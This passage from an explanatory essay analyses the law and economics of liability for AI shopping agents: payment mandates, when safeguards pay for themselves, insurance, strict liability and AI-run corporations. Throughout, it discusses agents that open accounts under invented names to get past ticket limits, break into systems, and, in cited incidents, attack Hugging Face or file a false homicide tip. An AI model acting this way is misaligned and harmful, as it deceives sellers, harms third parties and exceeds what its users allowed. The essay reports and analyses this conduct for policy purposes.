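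Verifiable Intent is designed to work with Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a mandate is a set of instructions signed by the user. She signs the final basket and price if she is present, or signs conditions beforehand, such as a maximum price, if she wants the agent to buy later without her. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an AI agent took part.

A mandate could change the result on a credit card. If it showed a limit of $120 and the seller saw it before charging $150, the seller could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority. The cardholder would still have to give up the tickets, because keeping them would count as a benefit. On a debit card, the mandate might make no difference under federal law, since she had still given the agent the means to pay. She would need the network or her bank to offer more protection than the law requires.

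The mandate would be less useful in the original ticket example. "Six tickets at up to $150 each" accurately describes the purchase, but it doesn't show whether the agent invented a customer to make it. A mandate that also named the account to use, or forbade opening new ones, would give the user better evidence. If the seller could see that two accounts were paying under the same mandate, it could stop the second order before charging her.

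## Whether developers gain by constraining their agents

A classifier that detects hacking, or a step that asks the user before opening an account, costs the developer money on every task. A developer that cares only about profit will add such a safeguard if it costs less than the liability it avoids. That liability is usually smaller than the harm, because some victims never discover what happened, some can't prove it, and others suffer losses that the law doesn't compensate.

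### When a safeguard pays for itself

Three fractions link the harm that a safeguard prevents to the money it saves the developer:

- *s* is the developer's share of the liability, after the user and other companies have borne theirs.
- *d* is the chance that a victim detects the breach and proves who was responsible.
- *f* is the fraction of the proven loss that the victim can recover, which depends on what the law compensates and what the developer can pay.

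The developer gains from the safeguard if:

cost of the safeguard < harm prevented × *s* × *d* × *f*

Suppose a safeguard costs $0.02 a task and cuts breaches, meaning tasks in which the agent uses impermissible means, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If each breach costs other people $200, expected harm falls from $0.20 a task to $0.02, so the safeguard prevents $0.18 of harm for $0.02. But if *s* is 0.5, *d* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.5, their product is 0.05, and the developer saves only $0.009 a task. It leaves the safeguard out because that saving is less than the $0.02 cost.

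Over 10 million tasks, the safeguard would prevent 9,000 breaches and $1.8 million of harm. The developer would spend $200,000 on it to avoid $90,000 of liability.

The safeguard pays for itself once the product of the three fractions reaches about 0.11, which is $0.02 divided by $0.18. If the developer bore all the liability (*s* = 1), or if every proven loss were fully compensated, either change alone would raise the product only to 0.10. Better detection alone would be enough if *d* rose from 0.2 to about 0.45.

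Nobody has measured these fractions for AI agents, but the law described so far suggests that all three are often low. The Ninth Circuit treated the user as the visitor to Amazon's store, and some developers' terms require users to cover claims. Both reduce *s*. A seller may never learn that two accounts serve the same customer, which reduces *d*. Courts rarely award negligence damages for purely financial loss, which reduces *f*.

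The result could be different for a break-in like the one in variant A. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hacking classifier costs $0.02 a task and cuts break-ins from 1 in a million tasks to 1 in 10 million. If each break-in costs other people $500,000, the classifier prevents $0.45 of harm a task. A seller would investigate a break-in much more thoroughly than two extra ticket sales, so *d* might be 0.8. With *s* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.3, the developer saves about $0.065 a task, which is more than the classifier costs, so it adds the classifier. On these numbers, a developer would guard against hacking but not against false names. Anthropic's released models have hacking classifiers, though the company may have had other reasons for building them.

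### Defendants who cannot pay

A victim can't collect more than the defendant has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects people and companies that might cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

In Shavell's model, the best level of care minimizes the cost of care plus the expected loss, *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident when *x* is spent on care, and *L* is the loss if one occurs. A risk-neutral person whose assets *y* are less than *L* minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. He therefore takes too little care, and with few enough assets he takes none. He also takes up risky activities too readily. Shavell gives the example of an electric company that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because it has only $100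 million to lose.

The large AI companies could easily pay for thousands of ticket disputes. A start-up that builds a shopping agent on someone else's model might have $1 million and cause $10 million of loss in one break-in. It could lose only its $1 million, so it would have about a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the break-in. A large company could put itself in a similar position by running its agent through a subsidiary with few assets.

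Shavell found the problem less severe when liability depends on negligence, because a developer that takes reasonable care then owes nothing, even for accidents that still happen. Under strict liability it would owe damages for those accidents, so care helps it only by making accidents less likely. The difference matters most for imperfect safeguards. A safeguard that prevents half of all breaches halves the developer's expected liability under strict liability, but eliminates it under negligence if a court considers the safeguard sufficient.

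Negligence may lose this advantage over strict liability when a court asks what the carelessness caused, according to Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Barbara Mangan, who study the economics of liability. They also found that a defendant's inability to pay and victims' reluctance to sue affect care differently and may partly cancel out. For example, if every victim sues the start-up, it pays $1 million of the $10 million in losses. If victims with only a tenth of the losses sue, it pays them in full, which still comes to $1 million. Multiplying a *d* of 0.1 by an *f* of 0.1 would give a bill of $100,000, so the simple formula can understate the incentive to take care when one accident could bankrupt the developer.

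### Harm that customers do to strangers

Makers of guns and lawnmowers also sell products that their customers may use to hurt other people. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005), Hay and Spier argue that only the customers should be liable if they can pay for all the harm they cause. Customers would then use the product carefully, pay extra for worthwhile safety features, and buy no more of it than its full cost justifies. If customers can't pay in full, Hay and Spier argue that they should pay what they can and the manufacturer should cover the rest.

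Most users could afford the damages for two extra tickets, but a seller will rarely seek them. Hay and Spier expect similar results when customers have money but courts seldom hold them responsible. On the invented numbers above, the safeguard would prevent $43.20 of harm and cost $4.80 for a user who runs 240 tasks a year. She would want it if she had to pay for all that harm, but if she expected to pay for 1%, it would be worth $0.43 to her and she would choose a cheaper agent without it.

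Two assumptions in the model make user liability look better than it would be for AI agents. Hay and Spier assume that buyers can see how safe a product is when they buy it, but a user can hardly tell how often an agent invents customers. They also assume that manufacturers can't control a product after selling it, but a developer can often monitor its agent, update it and stop it mid-task. Both differences strengthen the case for making the developer pay at least part of the loss.

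Manufacturer liability can also make harmless customers pay for the harm that others cause. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of its customers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If only the customers are liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys it. If the manufacturer is liable, the price rises to $13 to cover the average harm of $3. The harmless customers then stop buying, and the price rises to $310 because only the harmful ones remain.

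This objection is less serious if AI developers can tell their customers apart. A developer that sees users' tasks could charge more for buying scarce tickets, or require approval for it, without raising the price of ordering groceries. But it would have to watch its customers more closely.

A company that makes a model and the companies that build products on it may have different incentives. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) mathematically analyzed a market in which one model maker supplies several competing firms. Competition generally led the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The model maker could invest too little, because the fees it negotiated with each firm did not give it the full value of its safety work. This is worrying because that work benefits every product built on the model.

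Tsoy's analysis covers minor errors, not catastrophes, and two of its assumptions don't fit the ticket example well. It assumes that accidents cost the product firm money, through penalties or damage to its reputation, but a false account may cost only the seller. It also assumes that extra safety work never makes the model less useful, but an agent that refuses to open a second account will disappoint a user who wants six seats. If the safeguard in the example also spoiled 1 task in 1,000, and each failure cost the developer $10 in lost business, the safeguard's cost would rise from $0.02 to $0.03 a task.

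*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same economic reasoning to everyone involved in building and running an agent. A party that could reduce the harm but faces no liability will probably invest too little in reducing it. The book notes that the person who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not. It concludes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated this liability.

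### Moving, hiding and not looking

Liability can also change what a developer does without making its agent safer. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling in Amazon's case, Wilson Sonsini advised operators of AI agents to avoid connecting their own computers directly to other companies' websites. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) likewise suggests that a product's technical architecture may significantly affect its risk under the CFAA.

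A developer could follow this advice by moving its agent from a cloud browser to the user's own computer. The move benefits the user if her passwords stay on her device, but the agent would open just as many false accounts. In the invented example, a developer without the safeguard expects to pay $0.010 a task in liability, which would fall to $0.004 if the move cut its share *s* from 0.5 to 0.2. Adding the safeguard would then save the developer only $0.0036 a task instead of $0.009, so it would have even less reason to do so.

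The ruling also creates the incentive that Matthew Oliver warned about. It may not protect a developer with more control over its agent, so a cautious developer might give up the control it would need to stop a break-in.

Developers also have a reason to hide their agents from platforms. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that people who make or use AI agents will prefer, other things being equal, that nobody can easily trace the agents' actions to them. Suppose that an agent that identifies itself raises *d* from 0.2 to 0.6, because sellers can see which developer's agent opened each account. The developer then has four options, with these costs per task for the safeguard and expected liability together:

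| | No safeguard | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hides | $0.010 | $0.021 |
| Agent identifies itself | $0.030 | $0.023 |

The cheapest option for a developer is to hide its agent and leave out the safeguard. Identifying the agent and adding the safeguard costs $0.013 more per task, so a developer needs a reason other than cost to do both. Once the agent identifies itself, though, the safeguard is worth adding.

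A third temptation for developers is to avoid learning what their agents do. Logs of earlier break-ins help a claimant prove that the next one was foreseeable, and the BOTS Act's civil penalties depend on knowledge. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault in AI systems, goes further and proposes that the law treat a developer as having known about any possible harm that the system's logs or internal risk assessments identified. The better the system was at predicting harm, the more its developer would have to monitor and act on the predictions.

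This is fair to victims, but it could discourage developers from building systems that record risks. The paper partly addresses this by also holding developers to what a reasonable inquiry would have found, so they couldn't escape responsibility just by keeping no records. A court would still find it harder to decide what an inquiry would have shown than to read a log. Yao's proposal to count missing logs against the developer would reduce the advantage of keeping no records.

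### Reputation, access, insurance and regulators

A developer also has reasons to restrain its agent that don't depend on a victim winning a lawsuit.

Reputation gives developers the most reason to constrain an agent when it harms their own customers. A user whose agent spends $31.43 on a dozen eggs may cancel her subscription and complain publicly. But if the agent gets her two extra seats under a false name, she may recommend it to her friends. Some users want an agent that gets past websites' defenses, and Browser Use advertised that ability. Business customers may be more cautious. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions.

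Access to platforms is probably a stronger incentive for shopping agents. A developer whose agent identifies itself and respects purchase limits could negotiate permission to use a shop, as some developers already can through Shopify's checkout. In the example above, honesty and the safeguard would be worthwhile only if that permission were worth more than $0.013 a task, which is a small amount for an agent that earns a commission on each purchase. But Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta show that a large shop may refuse permission, and a developer that expects a refusal gains little by identifying its agent.

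Insurance would give developers a reason to constrain their agents if safer developers paid lower premiums. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that insures AI, report that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under "silent coverage", where older policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes may cover an agent although the insurer never considered or priced the risk. A careful developer and a careless one may therefore pay the same premium. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

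Better insurance pricing alone wouldn't solve the ticket problem. An insurer pays only the claims that its customer would otherwise have paid. If the safeguard reduces liability by $0.009 per task, it saves the insurer at most that much, so the insurer won't offer a discount large enough to cover the safeguard's $0.02 cost.

Regulators can impose penalties that don't depend on the victim's loss. In the example, adding the safeguard would lose the developer $0.011 a task on balance. An expected penalty of about $12 per breach would offset that loss. If the BOTS Act's maximum penalty of $53,088 applied to developers, the government would need to collect it for only about 1 breach in 4,300. It is still unclear whether a developer circumvents anything under that Act, and proving what the developer knew would be difficult.

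There is little public evidence that a lawsuit has made a developer restrain a consumer agent. Perplexity did not label Comet's assistant after Amazon's warnings, and the injunction against it never took effect. The clearest lesson lawyers have drawn from the case so far is about where to run an agent, not how it should behave.

Incidents seem to have influenced developers more than lawsuits have. Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards after their agents misbehaved, without a court order. But they mainly changed their testing, and only after serious or embarrassing events. A lesser problem, such as a false name on a ticket account, is unlikely to attract the same attention.

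### Strict liability for developers

Under strict liability, victims would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless, so *d* would rise. A rule that put the whole loss on the developer would raise *s* to 1. In the invented example, the higher share alone would not quite make the safeguard worth adding. If the law also required full compensation for financial losses, the product of the fractions would be 0.2 even without better detection. The safeguard would then save the developer $0.036 a task, so the developer would add it.

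Courts could also multiply damages to make up for undetected breaches. With the original numbers, a multiplier of 2.3 would be enough. But American courts normally reserve punitive damages for especially bad conduct, so a legislature would probably have to authorize the multiplier.

The main difficulty is deciding how much of the harm to attribute to the agent. A user who tells her agent to lie, or keeps using it after learning that it opens false accounts, should bear some of the loss. If the developer always paid, the user would have no reason to be careful, and other users would pay for her conduct through higher prices. A better rule, based on Yao's distinction, would reduce the developer's share when the user knowingly asked for or accepted the agent's methods.

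Strict liability could also favor start-ups with few assets, which could undercut established developers because they would never pay for a large accident. This problem would be worse than under negligence, so a legislature that adopted strict liability would have more reason to require insurance as well.

### Agents that refuse unlawful means

The law could require developers to build agents that refuse to act illegally, rather than only imposing liability after harm occurs. This is the idea behind *Law-Following AI: Designing AI Agents to Obey Human Laws* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter. A regulator could test for such refusals before a product goes on sale, and a developer that ignored the duty could face a penalty even if no victim noticed a breach, so the three fractions would matter much less.

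An agent often can't tell what is lawful. Opening a second ticket account may break the law in the United States but not in Britain. The agent would need to know where the user lives, what she plans to do with the tickets and how courts will rule on unsettled questions. If it refused whenever it was unsure, platforms could in effect make law through their terms of service.

A narrower duty would be more workable. It could require developers to build agents that don't invent identities, exploit security flaws or go around a block without approval from someone entitled to give it. Engineers can test for these acts without predicting how a court would rule. The duty would still miss new kinds of misconduct, just as Anthropic's list of forbidden acts didn't cover the false homicide tip its model submitted.

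In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards increased investment in safety, but strict ones also reduced companies' profits, which could slow adoption or drive the maker of the AI model out of the market. Shavell notes that how well safety regulation works depends on how well the regulator can write the rules. A company that follows the rules also doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may still run its product more often than it should.

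### Corporations run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A national registry would record its human owners, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate. The agent in charge could give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100, and a seller's computer could check those permissions in a fraction of a second.

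The registry would raise *d*, because a victim could trace an act to an A-corp and then to its owners. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough companies and users to join voluntarily, so they would eventually require agents that take significant actions to show these credentials, and businesses to check them. A seller would know that it was dealing with an A-corp but wouldn't normally learn the owner's name.

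The proposal also aims to influence the agents themselves. Agents need money and computing power to pursue their goals, and an A-corp that paid damages would have less of both. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect its managing agents to take precautions, whether or not those agents have feelings or care about the law. Over time, bankruptcy would remove the badly run A-corps and leave the well-run ones.

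This reasoning is more plausible for an agent that runs a warehouse for years than for one that spends ten minutes buying tickets. The ticket agent may have no further goals that a fine could affect. It would also be risky to assume that agents respond sensibly to incentives, since OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face even though the attack could not have improved their results.

The more basic problem is that A-corps could make it harder for victims to collect damages. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability, under which an owner normally loses only what she has put into the company. If a user gave her A-corp $1,000 and it exposed the data of 10,000 ticket buyers, it would have ten cents to pay each of them. Sellers could refuse to deal with an A-corp that had too little money, but the buyers in variant A never chose to deal with the A-corp.

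Arbel and colleagues reply that owners and developers would remain liable for their own negligence, and that courts could hold owners liable for the company's debts when they abused the company or gave it too little money. They would also consider removing limited liability if it worked badly in practice. The registry and the credentials don't depend on limited liability, so a legislature could adopt them and leave developers and users fully liable.

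Such a company would have some precedent in American law. Tennessee denies legal personhood to software by statute, but it also recognizes organizations that govern themselves partly through computer code.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require companies that run AI agents to insure against the harm the agents might cause. Victims of a small start-up could then collect from its insurer. Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay only $1,000. If he must buy $500,000 of coverage, he pays a premium of $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000.

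If an insurer can observe a policyholder's precautions, it can charge him less for taking them, which gives him a reason to be careful. If it can't, insurance may make him less careful, because the insurer pays for the accident and his premium is the same whether or not he takes precautions. Requiring insurance can also exclude people whose activity would be worthwhile but who can't afford the premium.

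An insurer can't easily judge an AI agent's risk from past claims, because a new model may behave differently from the one that led to those claims. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test agents directly, including by hiring people to attack them, and to base premiums partly on the results and on the safeguards installed. They also warn that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty update could produce claims against thousands of insured businesses at once.

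With good tests, compulsory insurance would be useful against break-ins by small developers' agents. It would do little about false ticket accounts, because the developers in those cases can already afford the damages but seldom have to pay them.

### A safe harbor for agents that identify themselves

A safe harbor protects a company from some liability if it meets set conditions. For AI agents, the conditions might be that the agent identifies itself to websites, keeps logs and stays within limits that an outside auditor has checked. *Resourced Authority* (2026) contains a formal version for organizations that deploy agents, though it doesn't cover identification to websites. The organization deposits a bond, which it loses if its agent causes verified harm. While the agent stays within its approved limits, the organization can't lose more than the bond. If the agent exceeds those limits,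 the organization's liability has no cap.

The offer would reward the openness that liability currently discourages. It would also let platforms recognize careful agents and report problems to the right company. But protection from liability is valuable only to a company that expects to be liable. In the invented example, a developer that identifies its agent and adds the safeguard would spend $0.020 a task even if the law excused it from all liability, while hiding the agent without a safeguard would cost $0.010. The developer would need at least another $0.010 a task, from better access to shops or from a penalty for hiding, to gain by accepting the offer.

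If a safe harbor were too generous, victims would bear the losses. A developer could pass an audit, identify its agent and then pay nothing when the agent read strangers' data. The version in *Resourced Authority* doesn't give complete immunity, since the bond remains at stake, but a bond that covers a few canceled tickets would be far too small for a data theft. The law could instead limit the protection to minor financial losses and keep full liability for break-ins, where a developer has the most reason to invest in safeguards.
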